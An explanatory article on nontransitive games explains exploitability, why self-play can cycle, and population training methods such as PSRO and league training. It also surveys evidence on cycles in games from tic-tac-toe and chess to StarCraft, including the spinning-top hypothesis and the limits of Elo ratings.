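# Nontransitive games, population diversity and what low exploitability guarantees

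## Games, strategies and worst-case opponents

In a nontransitive game, strategies beat one another in a cycle: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example, and similar cycles occur in poker and the video game StarCraft. These cycles complicate training a game-playing program, because a program that beats every opponent it has faced may still lose to a new one. AI developers often respond by training against a population, a finite set of strategies that grows during training. A common measure of the resulting program is its exploitability, which is roughly how much the best possible opponent would win against it.

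### Games and strategies

In a two-player zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single number, the payoff to the first player, describes how both have done. A pure strategy is a complete plan that fixes a player's move in every situation the player can tell apart. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, such as "rock half of the time, paper the other half". The payoff table has a row for each pure strategy of the first player and a column for each of the second. For rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, the payoffs to the player who picks the row are:

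| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The game is symmetric, so both players have the same strategies and swapping seats changes nothing. If u(x, y) is the average payoff of strategy x against strategy y, symmetry means that u(x, y) = −u(y, x). *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) applies the same equation to neural networks that play Go, chess or StarCraft. Each row of the payoff table then stands for a whole network, and the payoff can be the probability that one network beats the other, minus one half.

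Games with many moves can, in principle, also be written as a table. But a pure strategy for poker lists an action for every hand and every history of betting, so the table is exponentially larger than the game itself, and programmers rarely write it out. They work instead with policies, which give the probability of each action in each situation. In this literature, "policy" and "strategy" mean much the same thing.

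A best response to y is a strategy that scores as high as possible against y. Paper is the best response to always-rock and earns 1. Paper is also the best response to an even mixture of rock and paper. It wins half the games and ties the rest, for an average of ½, while scissors averages 0 and rock −½. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players choose each move with probability one third.

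In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a fixed average payoff, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. In a symmetric game that value is 0, so the equilibrium player never loses on average. The guarantee only limits losses. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy of choosing each move with equal probability wins nothing on average against an opponent who always plays rock, whereas always playing paper would win every round. With three or more players, or with payoffs that do not sum to zero, an equilibrium strategy does not in general offer this protection, so most of the theory of exploitability deals with two-player zero-sum games.

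### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of the equilibrium guarantee. Let x be what a program plays in the first seat, y what it plays in the second, and u the payoff to the first seat. Then

exploitability(x, y) = ½ · [ max u(x′, y) − min u(x, y′) ]

where the maximum runs over every first-seat strategy x′ in the game and the minimum over every second-seat strategy y′. The formula gives the average winnings of a worst-case opponent who plays half the games in each seat. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, use this version, and one of their test games makes plain why both seats must count. In 3x3 Dark Hex, a small board game in which players cannot see each other's stones, the first player wins every time under equilibrium play. A flawless second-seat strategy loses every game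 to a flawless opponent. Averaged over the two seats the opponent's winnings are ½ · (1 − 1) = 0, which is the right verdict on flawless play.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s in either seat. An opponent earns r − s on average by playing paper, p − r by playing scissors, and s − p by playing rock. The player's exploitability is the largest of these three values. Uniform play makes all three 0, so its exploitability is 0. Always playing the same move has exploitability 1, the worst possible value, because the opponent can win every time. A player who chooses rock half of the time and the other moves a quarter each has exploitability ¼, which the opponent earns by playing paper.

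Published exploitability figures may not be comparable, because researchers disagree on whether to include the factor of ½. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used software library for research on games, defines NashConv as the sum over players of what each could gain by switching to a best response, and exploitability as that sum divided by the number of players. Always-rock in both seats thus has a NashConv of 2 and an exploitability of 1. But *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) calls the sum itself exploitability. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does the same, and adds that game theorists more often take the maximum over players. To reproduce earlier results, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) first had to put them all on one scale,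 and chose the average. Below, "exploitability" always means the average over the two seats.

The definition also requires an exact best response, chosen from all strategies in the game. A computer can find one in small games, but in large games researchers must use the best opponent they can train, whose winnings give only a lower bound on exploitability.

### Why self-play can go in circles

The simplest way to train a game-playing program is self-play, in which the program repeatedly plays its own latest version and learns to beat it. This method has worked very well in chess and Go. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that it relies on the assumption of transitivity, which means that a version that beats the last one also beats those before it. The assumption would hold if a single skill rating decided every match.

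Training each new version of a program to beat the last fails at once in rock-paper-scissors. A program that favours rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the company's account of its StarCraft program, uses this sequence to explain how an agent ends up "chasing its tail". Each version has a perfect record against its predecessor but loses to the version before that. Every version has exploitability 1, so even unlimited training brings no progress. Learning methods that can represent mixed strategies also need further precautions, without which their probabilities generally cycle, diverge or move chaotically instead of settling at the equilibrium.

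In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues compared training methods in a reduced setting with one map and one match-up. Pure self-play reached an Elo rating (a score computed from match results) of 1519, while a method that trained against all past versions equally reached 1143. But the self-play agent forgot more about how to beat its past versions. Its lowest win rate against any of them averaged 46%, compared with 69% for the other method.

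Lanctot and colleagues found a related weakness in laser tag, a game that is not zero-sum. They trained pairs of programs in separate runs that differed only in the random seed, then swapped partners between runs. The average reward fell by 34% on the smallest map, from 30.44 to 20.03, and by 72% on the largest, from 20.15 to 5.71, because each program had adapted to the partner it had trained with. When they trained programs against mixtures of earlier ones instead, the losses shrank to 5.5% and 15%.

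Keeping a population of strategies leaves old ones available as opponents, so a new strategy cannot benefit from forgetting how to beat them. It also allows several strategies to be mixed, and a mixture can be much harder to exploit than any of the strategies in it.

A population is not always necessary. Rudolph and colleagues made 7,000 training runs on five games with hidden information and found that population-based methods did not outperform well-tuned policy-gradient self-play, which adjusts a network's action probabilities to raise its score. The successful versions also reward randomness and limit the size of each update, which both counteract cycling. The comparison covered only the original form of each population method, and four of the five games resemble one another. More recently, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid,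 2026) described a program for a real-time strategy game that was trained by plain self-play in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Those scores show that the program is very strong against these two players, but not that its exploitability is low.

### The population training loop

Most population methods repeat the same four steps:

1. Play the members of the population against each other and record the average results in a payoff table. This table defines a small game, the meta-game, in which choosing a move means choosing a member.
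2. Choose a probability mixture over the members, the meta-strategy.
3. Train a new strategy to score as high as possible against that mixture. The procedure that does this, usually reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), goes by the name of oracle.
4. Add the new strategy to the population and return to the first step.

*A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) calls the phases "complete", "solve" and "expand". In the "expand" phase, the opponents stay fixed while the new strategy learns, so the learner faces an unchanging environment and any standard reinforcement-learning method will do. Repeating the phases takes a lot of computation. Every pass requires a full training run, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies the games needed to fill in the table as the main computational burden.

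In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the loop can start with a population that holds only rock. The best response is paper, which joins the population. In the meta-game between rock and paper, the equilibrium is to always play paper, so the next best response is scissors, which joins too. With all three moves present, the equilibrium of the meta-game is the uniform mixture. No strategy earns more than 0 against it, so the loop can stop.

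This run solved for a Nash equilibrium at each step, so it is an instance of double oracle. The named versions of the loop differ mainly in how they choose the mixture.

**Fictitious play**, the oldest version, gives equal weight to every past best response, so it needs no payoff table. George Brown proposed it in 1949 as a way to compute equilibria. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts that Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that it converges in two-player zero-sum games, and *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) describes several variants from the last few years. Starting from rock, its first six choices can be rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors (paper and scissors tie after the third choice, and here scissors is chosen). The exploitability of the average strategy falls from 1 to ½, then to ⅓, and reaches ⅙ after the sixth choice, although each choice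 on its own has exploitability 1. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley showed that the procedure can fail outside zero-sum games, using a variation on rock-paper-scissors in which it never reaches an equilibrium.

**Double oracle** uses a Nash equilibrium of the meta-game. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, by McMahan, Gordon and Blum, introduced it to plan a robot's path through a building where an adversary chooses the camera positions. Each side keeps a list of strategies and repeatedly adds an exact best response to the other's current mixture. When neither side has a new best response to add, the mixtures are an equilibrium of the whole game. Rock-paper-scissors requires all three strategies, but larger games can need only a small fraction of theirs. On a map of 54 by 45 cells with 328 possible camera placements, the algorithm finished in 47 rounds and 8.4 seconds,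 while solving the full problem directly took 104.2 seconds.

**Policy-Space Response Oracles**, or PSRO, lets the developer use any rule for choosing the mixture, most often a Nash equilibrium of the meta-game. Lanctot and colleagues introduced it as a common framework for the earlier methods. They favoured rules that keep a minimum probability on every member, so that the new strategy also trains against opponents the equilibrium would leave out. PSRO becomes fictitious play with equal weights, and double oracle with an equilibrium and exact best responses. It replaces exact best responses with approximate ones from reinforcement learning and estimates the payoff table from sampled games, so it can be used on games too large to write down.

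**League training** gives each learner its own mixture of opponents, weighted mostly towards those it still loses to. Vinyals and colleagues developed it for AlphaStar. By default, a learner meets each past player with probability proportional to (1 − w)ᵏ, where w is the learner's win rate against that player and k is a positive number. A larger k gives more weight to the hardest opponents. With k = 1 and win rates of 100%, 50% and 20% against three opponents, the learner never plays the first, plays the second in 38% of games and the third in 62%. The league's main agents spent half of their training on such matches and 35% on self-play. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to expose weaknesses in the main agents or the whole league, even if their own play was easy to beat. After 44 days the league had produced almost 900 players, and the final main agents ranked above 99.8% of rated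 humans. The human opponents in those ranked games did not know whom they were facing, and Vinyals and colleagues note that such conditions do not directly measure how well AlphaStar would do against someone who could play it repeatedly and look for a weakness.

The payoff table has the same limitation. It contains only matches between members of the population, so doing well in it does not guarantee doing well against an opponent outside the population. When the population in the example above consisted of rock and paper, always-paper could not lose to either of them, but an opponent playing scissors would have beaten it every time.

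## Nontransitivity and how much of it real games contain

If a single skill rating decides every match, only a stronger player can beat the best member of a population, but in a game with cycles, an opponent that loses to most of the population may still beat its best member. How well success within a population predicts success against new opponents therefore depends on how common cycles are. Researchers have measured how common they are in games from tic-tac-toe to StarCraft, but the results depend on which strategies they compare and what they mean by "transitive".

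### Four properties with similar names

In a symmetric zero-sum game, strategy x beats strategy y if its average payoff u(x, y) is positive. Such a game can have any of these properties:

- **Transitive**: every strategy has a rating f, and the payoff is the difference between the ratings, u(x, y) = f(x) − f(y).
- **Monotonic**: the payoff is an increasing function of that difference, u(x, y) = σ(f(x) − f(y)). The Elo system has this form. A lead of 200 points corresponds to a 76% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points to 91%.
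- **Cyclic**: the payoffs of each strategy average to zero over all opponents, so wins against some come with losses against others. Rock-paper-scissors is cyclic.
- **Set-transitive**: whenever x beats y and y beats z, x also beats z. The size of the wins does not matter.

Balduzzi and colleagues defined the first three this way, but usage varies. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) uses "monotonic" for set-transitive games, and *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) uses "fully transitive".

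Every transitive game is monotonic, and every monotonic game is set-transitive, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose player A beats B in 60% of games and C in 60%, while B beats C in 90%. The game is set-transitive, with A first, B second and C last, but no ratings fit these numbers. A would have to be rated further above C than B is, so A would have to beat C at least 90% of the time.

### Splitting a game into a transitive and a cyclic part

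Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. The theorem assumes a compact set of strategies (any finite set qualifies), payoffs with well-defined averages, and a probability distribution over the strategies, which determines how much each opponent counts.

To prove this, let the rating f(x) be the average payoff of x against opponents drawn from the distribution. The transitive part of the game is f(x) − f(y), and the remainder is u(x, y) − f(x) + f(y). Because one side's gain is the other's loss, the ratings average to zero. Averaging the remainder over all opponents y therefore gives f(x) − f(x) + 0 = 0, so the remainder is cyclic. The two parts are orthogonal, meaning their product averages to zero over all pairs of strategies. Their squared sizes therefore add up to the squared size of the whole game, so the cyclic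 share is well defined.

The three players above provide an example. Let the payoff be the probability of winning minus one half, and let each player count equally. The average payoffs, including the 0 that each player scores against itself, are 0.07 for A, 0.10 for B and −0.17 for C. The game then splits as follows:

| Match | Payoff | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +0.10 | −0.03 | +0.13 |
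| B against C | +0.40 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| C against A | −0.10 | −0.23 | +0.13 |

In the cyclic part, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, although the game itself has no cycle. This part makes up 30% of the game by squared size. Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020), in *The Network HHD*, propose the size of the cyclic part as a measure of intransitivity. This size measures how far payoffs depart from differences of ratings. The game itself has a cycle only if the cyclic part outweighs the transitive part in every match around the loop.

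The split also depends on which players are in the population. With one copy each of rock, paper and scissors, every rating is 0 and the game is purely cyclic. Adding a second copy of rock raises paper's rating to +¼ and lowers scissors' rating to −¼. Paper is now rated above scissors, though it still loses every game to scissors. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes the same weakness in Elo, whose prediction errors can rise very quickly as near-copies of a player join the pool.

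Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, proved a general result on how final Elo ratings can depend on the schedule of games. They assume fixed win probabilities, no draws, and a fixed schedule that links all players directly or through others. Each schedule then has exactly one set of final ratings, at which the expected change is zero. The log-odds of a win with probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the log-odds of A against B and of B against C do not always add up to those of A against C, at least two schedules give different final ratings.

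Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 75% of games. If the only matches are A–B and B–C, A finishes 191 Elo points above B and 382 above C. If the only matches are B–C and C–A, B finishes first and A last, even though the players' skills are the same.

### The disc game

The disc game of Balduzzi and colleagues makes it possible to draw cycles and rankings on paper. A strategy is a point x = (x₁, x₂) in a disc around the origin, and the payoff is

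u(x, y) = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁

A strategy beats every point that lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. The points A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87) are evenly spaced at distance 1 from the centre. The payoff of A against B is u(A, B) = 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87, and the same calculation gives 0.87 for B against C and for C against A, so the three points form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. Moving them all halfway to the centre keeps the cycle but cuts the payoffs to a quarter, about 0.22. The centre scores 0 against every point, so it is an equilibrium strategy. If all points of the disc are equally likely, the payoffs against opposite points cancel, so every strategy has an average payoff of 0 and the game is cyclic.

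In a larger disc, consider the points P = (1, 0), Q = (1, 1) and R = (1, 2). Between any two of them, the payoff reduces to y₂ − x₂, a difference of ratings. P beats Q by 1, Q beats R by 1, and P beats R by 2, so a developer with only these three in the population would see a perfectly transitive ranking with P at the top. If S = (−1, −1) then joins, it beats P, ties with Q and loses to R, the weakest of the original three.

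Bertrand and colleagues proved that a cycle runs through all the points if the origin lies inside the polygon they span, and that the points are set-transitive if it lies outside. They set aside the borderline case, where the origin is on the edge. P, Q and R lie to one side of the origin, but the polygon they form with S contains it. Balduzzi and colleagues caution more generally that a strategy that looks inferior may belong to a cycle that is only partly represented in the population.

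Similar strategies are especially likely to form a transitive ranking. Cebra and Strang (2024), in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, argue that this helps explain why real competitive systems are mostly hierarchical. Their result requires a smooth payoff function, and the disc game shows why it holds. Two similar strategies can be written as c + a and c + b, where c is a shared starting point away from the centre and a and b are small changes. The payoff between them is a difference of ratings plus the term a₁b₂ − a₂b₁. If the changes become ten times smaller, the difference of ratings shrinks tenfold, but the extra term shrinks a hundredfold. A population of slightly altered copies of one program may therefore look far more transitive than the game it plays.

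### The spinning-top hypothesis

Czarnecki and colleagues proposed a common shape for the games that people enjoy. They argue that such games reward practice, so experienced players beat beginners, but also leave room for styles that counter one another. Style matters most at intermediate skill. Near the top, strategies have few weaknesses for a particular style to exploit, so skill decides most matches. A small number of strategies at the very bottom lose to almost everything, usually by design. If height represents skill and width represents the extent of the cycles at that skill, the shape resembles a spinning top.

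There is a strong reason to expect a narrow tip in chess and Go. In a finite game without chance or hidden information, some pure strategy at least breaks even against every opponent when it plays both seats. Every member of a cycle loses to some other member, so this strategy cannot be part of one. This argument does not extend to poker, where good play requires mixing.

For the wide middle, Czarnecki and colleagues offer a theorem about very long cycles. They call a game n-bit communicative if each player can pass n bits of information to the other, through moves alone, while both a win and a loss are still possible. In such a game, the theorem states, any table of wins, draws and losses among up to 2ⁿ strategies describes some real set of pure strategies. The only condition is that the table be consistent, with a loss for y wherever x has a win. The proof constructs the strategies:

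1. Give each strategy a number, and give all of them a copy of the table.
2. In the opening, each strategy uses its moves to spell out its own number in binary.
3. Each strategy reads the opponent's number from the opponent's moves.
4. Both look up the result for this pair and follow a line of play, fixed in advance, that leads to it. One exists because every result in the table is still possible.

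If the table is filled in so that each strategy beats every lower-numbered one, except that strategy 1 beats the last, the strategies form a cycle with 2ⁿ members.

Rock-paper-scissors is 0-bit communicative, because the first move ends the game. Czarnecki and colleagues computed a value of 5.58 bits for tic-tac-toe, enough for any payoff table of 47 strategies. For Go, they divide the board into two halves of 180 points and leave the centre point empty. Each player fills one half, using the order of the stones to carry the message, and then the player due to lose can resign. The 180! possible orders carry more than 1,000 bits, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In StarCraft and similar games, a player who makes 60 harmless movements per second can send 36,000 bits in ten minutes.

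These are all lower bounds, and actual cycles can be more extensive. In a small guessing game that Czarnecki and colleagues built, the theorem guarantees a cycle of only four strategies, but the 161 pure strategies form more than 140 cycles.

However, the proof has little bearing on ordinary play. Its strategies win because their opponents recognise a code and lose on purpose. No outsider could beat a serious Go program this way, because the program would have to cooperate. Czarnecki and colleagues consider it unlikely that a person would play such strategies, and place them in the middle of the spinning top because they aim at neither winning nor losing. The theorem also applies to every table, including one with no cycles. The same construction can therefore produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ Go strategies in a strict ranking, so it cannot show that cycles outnumber rankings or that cycles are concentrated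 at middling skill.

A further calculation for tic-tac-toe does provide evidence about the shape. Czarnecki and colleagues restricted the game to players who search a fixed number of moves ahead and recomputed the guaranteed cycle length, which fell rapidly as the search became deeper. The result covers every strategy of this kind without sampling, but tic-tac-toe is simple enough that a nine-move search solves it completely.

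### Nash clustering

To look for the shape in data, Czarnecki and colleagues needed to separate skill from cycles in any payoff table. Their method, Nash clustering, computes a Nash equilibrium of the table and puts the strategies that have positive probability in it into the first cluster. It then removes those strategies and repeats the process on the rest, forming a new cluster each time, until none remain. If there are several equilibria, it uses the one with maximum entropy, which spreads probability most evenly. A cluster's position in the sequence indicates skill, and its size is the measure of nontransitivity.

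In this table of five strategies, each entry is the result for the strategy in the row:

| | V | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **V** | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| **W** | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| **X** | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| **Y** | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| **Z** | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

V beats everything, so the equilibrium is to play V alone, and V is the first cluster. Among the other four, W beats X, X beats Y and Y beats W. Playing these three with equal probability earns 0 against each of them and +⅓ against Z. This mixture is the equilibrium among these four, so W, X and Y form the second cluster and Z the third. The cluster sizes are 1, 3 and 1, which is the spinning-top shape on a very small scale.

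Z beats W even though Z is in a later cluster. The order holds only between whole clusters. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that if each side may play any mixture of strategies from its own cluster, the side with the earlier cluster at least breaks even. They also prove that any new strategy that beats every member of a cluster must belong to an earlier cluster.

Cluster size is an imperfect guide to cycles. Z is alone in its cluster but belongs to a cycle, since W beats X, X beats Z and Z beats W. Conversely, ten strategies that always draw with each other and beat everything else would form a cluster of ten that contains no cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the maximum-entropy rule can make the upper part of the shape heavier than necessary.

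### Evidence from game-playing programs

Czarnecki and colleagues applied the method to eight small games: tic-tac-toe, a reversed version in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, and Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For each game they created 2,000 programs: 950 that searched up to nine moves ahead and tried to win, 900 that searched in the same way but tried to lose, and 150 that used Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by simulating games. They made 50 copies of each setting, each with a different random seed. Each pair of programs played two games, one in each seat. After they removed programs with identical results, about 1,000 remained per game on average. In all eight games the clusters were largest at middling skill and smaller at higher and lower skill.

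These programs are a tiny and unusual sample of the possible strategies. Tic-tac-toe alone has about 10⁵⁶⁷ pure strategies that behave differently. In the basic version of the search programs, the random seed matters only where the search fails to reach the end of the game. Fifty seeds can therefore give a shallow searcher fifty different behaviours, but a deep searcher may play the same moves with all of them. This choice of programs may cause part of the narrowing at the top, and the 900 programs that tried to lose help create the lower tip.

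A ninth payoff table came from the AlphaStar league, whose agents used all three StarCraft races. It also had the shape of a top, but Czarnecki and colleagues warn that it describes AlphaStar's training rather than StarCraft itself. They would have expected only the upper cone, because no AlphaStar agent tried to lose. The lower tip appeared because later agents had trained to beat the earliest ones, which had no chance to learn a defence.

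Some games, such as Blotto, do not fit this pattern. In Blotto, two players secretly distribute units over several fields, and the player with more units on a field wins it. With ten units and five fields there are about 1,000 pure strategies, and the clusters keep growing as skill increases. The fields are interchangeable, so a player who favours some of them is predictable, and the best play mixes over all possible arrangements. Kuhn poker, a three-card test case for researchers, looked similar. Czarnecki and colleagues respond that theorists designed these games for study and that people do not play them for enjoyment. But Kuhn poker involves hidden cards and bluffing, as does the poker that people do play, and the eight board games in the sample have no hidden information. The evidence for a narrow top is therefore weakest for games with hidden information, where cycles are hardest to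 avoid.

Random numbers can also produce the shape. Czarnecki and colleagues drew ratings for 1,000 imaginary strategies from a bell curve and set each payoff to the difference between the two ratings plus random noise. The clusters again formed a spinning top. Most ratings on a bell curve lie near the average, so that is where the most strategies are close enough in rating for noise to create cycles. When they instead spread Elo ratings evenly between 0 and 2,000 and added noise, the clusters grew along the skill axis, and they count these games among those that do not fit the spinning-top shape. A wide middle may therefore reflect where most of the strategies are rather than the rules of the game.

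### Evidence from human chess

*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) looked for the same shape in games between people. The study used 120,000 games from each month of 2013 to 2020 on the chess server Lichess, plus the 2019 games from another server, FICS. A table of complete chess strategies would be far too large, so the study grouped players into bins by Elo rating and treated each bin as one strategy. The payoff between two bins is the average result, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and both colours count equally. For pairings with no recorded games, the study used the result that the Elo formula predicts.

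They then computed the Nash clusters and counted the three-step cycles through each bin. Cluster size and the number of cycles both peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700 and declined on either side, in every year and on both servers. When they ran a simple training procedure on the tables, it reached the strongest bins with populations of 50 or more, roughly the size of the largest clusters.

The 1300–1700 range also contains most players. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that players get stuck at this level because they face so many counter-strategies. But Lichess gives every newcomer a rating of 1500, which by itself explains some of the crowding.

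The way they built the tables could also create a peak. They used the Elo formula to fill in pairings without games. The formula never produces a cycle, so these pairings add none, and they are most common where there are few players. Neighbouring bins are almost equally strong, so luck can decide which has the better average result, and some will form cycles by chance. Running the procedure on simulated players whose results follow the Elo formula exactly would show how much of the peak is real.

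Grouping players by rating also discards information about playing style, which matters most for the hypothesis. Each bin mixes aggressive and cautious players, so its average hides any cycle between their styles. The tables can show only whether, say, players rated 1500 do unexpectedly well against those rated 1550. The study is therefore weak evidence for rock-paper-scissors relations between ways of playing chess.

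### Does a poor Elo fit show that a game has cycles?

Bertrand and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the spinning-top paper, argue that real games are mostly set-transitive but not additive, meaning that their log-odds don't add up in the way Elo requires. If they are right, Elo can fail badly even in a game without cycles.

The earlier example, in which A beats B and C in 60% of games and B beats C in 90%, belongs to a family of games used to prove this. When all pairs play equally often, Elo ranks players by their average results. B averages 65% and A averages 60%, so Elo rates B about 25 points higher. It then predicts that A will beat B in 46% of games, though A actually wins 60%. More data would not correct this error, because it comes from the Elo formula.

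As an alternative, Bertrand and colleagues describe each player by two numbers, a strength s and a consistency c. The log-odds of player i beating player j are

cᵢ · cⱼ · (sᵢ − sⱼ)

The stronger player is always the favourite, but consistency makes a player more likely to beat weaker opponents and to lose to stronger ones. In the example, A can be slightly stronger than B but much less consistent. If all consistencies equal 1, the formula reduces to Elo.

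This formula is a disc game in other coordinates if all points lie on one side of the origin. Any table of log-odds is a sum of disc games, and Bertrand and colleagues prove that at most one of these components can be transitive. In a transitive component, one coordinate can be made positive for every player. Two components cannot both have such a coordinate, because the components are orthogonal and two lists of positive numbers are never orthogonal. They call a game transitive if its largest component is transitive.

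They tested the method by hiding 20% of a payoff table and predicting the missing entries. On a purely cyclic disc game, Elo had a mean squared error of 0.079, while the new method's error was close to zero. The new method also predicted better than Elo on average across the tables from Czarnecki and colleagues, with the largest gains for cyclic games such as Blotto and Kuhn poker. For Go and AlphaStar, the largest component was transitive.

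The human data covered 4.7 million Lichess games between strong players and 1.7 million StarCraft tournament games. When Bertrand and colleagues kept only pairs of chess players who had played each other more than 80 times, the main component was fully transitive. In StarCraft, the ranking was less clear even with a threshold of 200 games. Bertrand and colleagues conclude that both games are transitive, and chess more so.

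The argument about Elo is sound, and it removes one common reason for believing in cycles. The evidence that real games have few cycles is weaker. All components other than the main one are cyclic, and a transitive main component does not rule out cycles among players of similar strength. With 80 games between two players, chance alone shifts the observed win rate by about 6 percentage points, so small advantages can't be detected. The chess records include only games in which one player was rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200. The spinning-top hypothesis predicts few cycles at that level, so the result is compatible with both views. In the StarCraft data, Bertrand and colleagues combined each player's games across all races, which may hide cycles between particular match-ups.

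*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* takes the other side, citing violations of transitivity among Go programs and the chess study of Sanjaya and colleagues. Examples like these show that cycles exist in games thought to be transitive, but not how often a player would meet one.

Recent work has concentrated on predicting match results. Lin and Wu (2025), in *Online Learning of Counter Categories and Ratings in PvP Games*, give each player a rating and a category. After every match, their method updates the ratings and a table of corrections, which records how much better one category does against another than the ratings suggest. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports tests of the method on four games, with up to 81 categories. The task was to judge whether one side was stronger than, weaker than or equal to the other. In rock-paper-scissors and the strategy game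 Age of Empires II, the method was about as accurate as a more complex method based on neural networks.

When such categories improve predictions, ratings alone are leaving something out, but not necessarily a cycle. The example of A, B and C has no cycle, yet three categories would be enough to correct every Elo error in it. A direct test for cycles has to find three strategies that beat one another in a loop, with enough games in each pairing to rule out luck.

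## Robustness inside a population and in the whole game

A developer often has only some of the strategies in a cycle. Partway through the rock-paper-scissors training run described earlier, the population contained only always-rock and always-paper. Three measures of how hard this population is to beat range from 0, the best possible value, to 1, the worst.

### Three numbers for one population

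The policy hull of a population is the set of all strategies a player can obtain by choosing at random among its members. Here it contains every strategy that plays paper with some probability p and rock with probability 1 − p. Against such a strategy, an opponent earns on average 1 − p with paper, p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 with scissors, and −p with rock.

Within-population exploitability is the most an opponent can win using only the population's own members. If the population is rock and paper, the opponent's best reply to a mixture that plays paper with probability p is always paper, which earns 1 − p on average. This is 0 when p = 1, so the meta-game equilibrium, always playing paper, has a within-population exploitability of 0.

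In the whole game, always-paper has exploitability 1, because scissors beats it every time.

Population exploitability is the lowest exploitability, measured against the whole game, of any strategy in the hull. An opponent who knows p earns the larger of 1 − p and 2p − 1. As p rises, the first falls and the second grows, so the larger is smallest when they are equal, at p = ⅔. The safest mixture therefore plays paper two thirds of the time and rock one third, and the population exploitability is ⅓.

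| Strategy | Most that rock or paper can win | Most that any opponent can win |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 1 | 1 |
| ½ rock, ½ paper | ½ | ½ |
| ⅓ rock, ⅔ paper | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Always paper | 0 | 1 |

A developer who sees only the middle column will pick always-paper, which is as exploitable as always-rock. The difference between the two columns is how much more an opponent can gain by using strategies outside the population. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) splits exploitability the same way, into a part from inside the population and a remainder from outside. The split is 0 + 1 for always-paper and ⅓ + 0 for the safest mixture.

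The meta-game equilibrium can be a poor choice even in a game without cycles. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, constructed this example:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| **B** | +1 | 0 | −5 |
| **C** | +2 | +5 | 0 |

C beats B, and both B and C beat A, so the game is set-transitive. If the population contains only A and B, the meta-game equilibrium is to always play B. But C wins 5 from B and only 2 from A, so a mixture that plays B with probability q loses 2 + 3q to C. In the whole game, the equilibrium is therefore the most exploitable mixture of A and B, and always playing A is the least exploitable, even though A loses to B.

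The gap is smaller in less contrived cases. The same study drew random populations of strategies for three-card Kuhn poker. Across 15 populations with five, seven or nine strategies per player, the meta-game equilibrium had an average exploitability of 0.26 chips per game. The least exploitable mixtures that the search found averaged 0.16. In two of the populations, there was almost no difference.

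### What a payoff table leaves open

No calculation on the payoff table alone can close this gap. Take any finite population and add a strategy z that wins the same amount c > 0 from every member. Against a mixture that plays member i with probability xᵢ, the new strategy earns

u(z, x) = Σ xᵢ · u(z, i) = Σ xᵢ · c = c

so it beats every mixture as well. The results among the old members are the same whether or not z exists. Since c can be as large as the biggest payoff in the game, the table is compatible with the worst possible exploitability for every strategy in the hull.

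The game in the proof is invented, and the rules of a particular game may exclude such a strategy. In tic-tac-toe, for example, no opponent can beat a flawless player. But showing this requires analysing the rules or searching the game, because a table of match results would look the same even if every member of the population shared a weakness that none of them had learned to attack.

Balduzzi and colleagues describe this limit in terms of cycles. They warn that a strategy that appears inferior may belong to a partially observed cycle, and conclude that a finite population supports no strong claims about the whole game without further assumptions about the game's structure. They compare the problem to exploration in reinforcement learning, where a learner cannot know the value of actions it has never tried.

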